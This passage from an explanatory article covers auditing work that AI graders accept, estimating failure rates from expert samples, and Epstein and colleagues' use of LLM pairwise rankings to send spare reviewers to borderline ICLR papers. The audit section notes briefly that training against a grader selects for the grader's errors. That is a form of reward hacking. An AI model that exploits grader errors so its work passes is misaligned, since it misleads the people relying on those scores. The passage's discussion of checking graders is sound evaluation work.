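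The formula assumes that each new option gives the rater a separate chance of finding something acceptable. Suppose a code review scores 0.8. If it is the only option, the predicted chance that the rater refuses it is 31%. Adding a nearly identical review with the same score lowers the predicted chance of refusing both to 18%, although a programmer who dislikes one would almost certainly dislike the other. The paper treats this as a tolerable approximation and notes that similar options would need a more complicated model. Outputs from one AI model on the same task are often similar, so the problem could be common in best-of-n selection.

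The zero also means only that these raters found the work acceptable. If they overlook a false citation, work that contains it can still pass. The developer has to ask the extra question while collecting the comparisons, because a record that A is better than B doesn't show whether the rater would have rejected both.

### Auditing accepted work

An audit measures how often accepted work turns out to be bad, which is what the editor most needs to know. The developer draws a random sample of the items above the pass mark and has experts examine each one thoroughly, without knowing the scores. Mixing in some rejected items keeps the experts from assuming that every item passed, and shows how much good work the mark rejects.

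Suppose the experts examine 60 accepted items and find nothing wrong. If 5% of all accepted items were bad, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. One bad item among the 60 would raise that limit to nearly 8%. To lower the limit to 1%, the experts would have to examine about 300 items without finding a bad one.

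A much smaller audit is enough to expose a bad pass mark. In the journal example, three-quarters of the published papers were unsound, so a sample of five would almost certainly include at least one unsound paper. It makes sense to start with a small audit and run a larger one only if the first goes well.

The result depends on how well the experts check. If they recognise 80% of bad items, a clean sample of 60 puts an upper limit of about 6%, rather than 5%, on the true failure rate. Thorough checking is also slow. OpenAI's contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a critique of one short program. At that rate, 60 items would take 50 hours, and full papers would take far longer.

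An audit also applies only to the pool it was done on, even if the grader and the mark stay the same. If the 20th paper's score in the poor pool becomes a fixed mark, 25% of the papers above it in that pool are sound, compared with 75% in the pool with 100 sound papers. A journal that audits its mark in a month of strong submissions could therefore publish many more bad papers if it later receives many weak ones. The developer should repeat the audit when the field or the writing model changes, and especially after training against the grader, because that training selects for the grader's errors.

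### Using a ranking to assign reviewers

Epstein and colleagues propose a use for rankings that needs no pass mark. Large conferences usually have slightly more reviewers than they need to give every paper the minimum number of reviews. Before anyone reads the papers, an LLM judge would compare them in pairs and rank them. The spare reviewers would then go to papers near the expected line between acceptance and rejection, where another opinion is most likely to matter. People would still make every decision, and they would not see the ranking.

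The researchers tested the idea on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2025. GPT-5-mini made 20,000 comparisons for about $120, reading up to ten pages of each paper. It ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 70.8% of the time. Of the 30% of papers closest to the expected line, 41% were also borderline according to the human reviews, compared with 30% for a random choice.

They then estimated what an extra review is worth. They took papers with at least four reviews, removed one review at a time, and used a formula based on the remaining scores to predict whether the decision would change. It changed 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others. The expected benefit over assigning the spare reviews at random is:

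improved decisions = (overlap × s − s²) × number of papers × extra rate of change

Here s is the share of papers that get an extra review. With an overlap of 0.41, s of 0.3 and 30,000 papers, about 990 more of the extra reviews reach borderline papers. Multiplying 990 by 0.024 gives about 24 improved decisions, and the uncertainty in the 2.4 points alone gives a range of roughly 3 to 45 decisions. The formula also counts every changed decision as an improvement, which an extra reviewer can't guarantee.

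Twenty-four decisions out of 30,000 is a small gain, but Epstein and colleagues estimate that it would cost only $1,800 to $3,600 for a conference of that size. A mistake does little harm, since a paper the judge ranks wrongly still gets the normal number of human reviews. They also suggest giving some of the spare reviews to random papers, so that authors and reviewers can't tell which papers the judge considered borderline. Those random reviews could also show how much an extra review changes decisions.

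The same approach could decide which AI-written manuscripts get a second expert reader, provided that at least one expert reads every manuscript. If experts have time to read only 100 of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released, and they choose the highest-scoring ones, the ranking in effect rejects the other 622.
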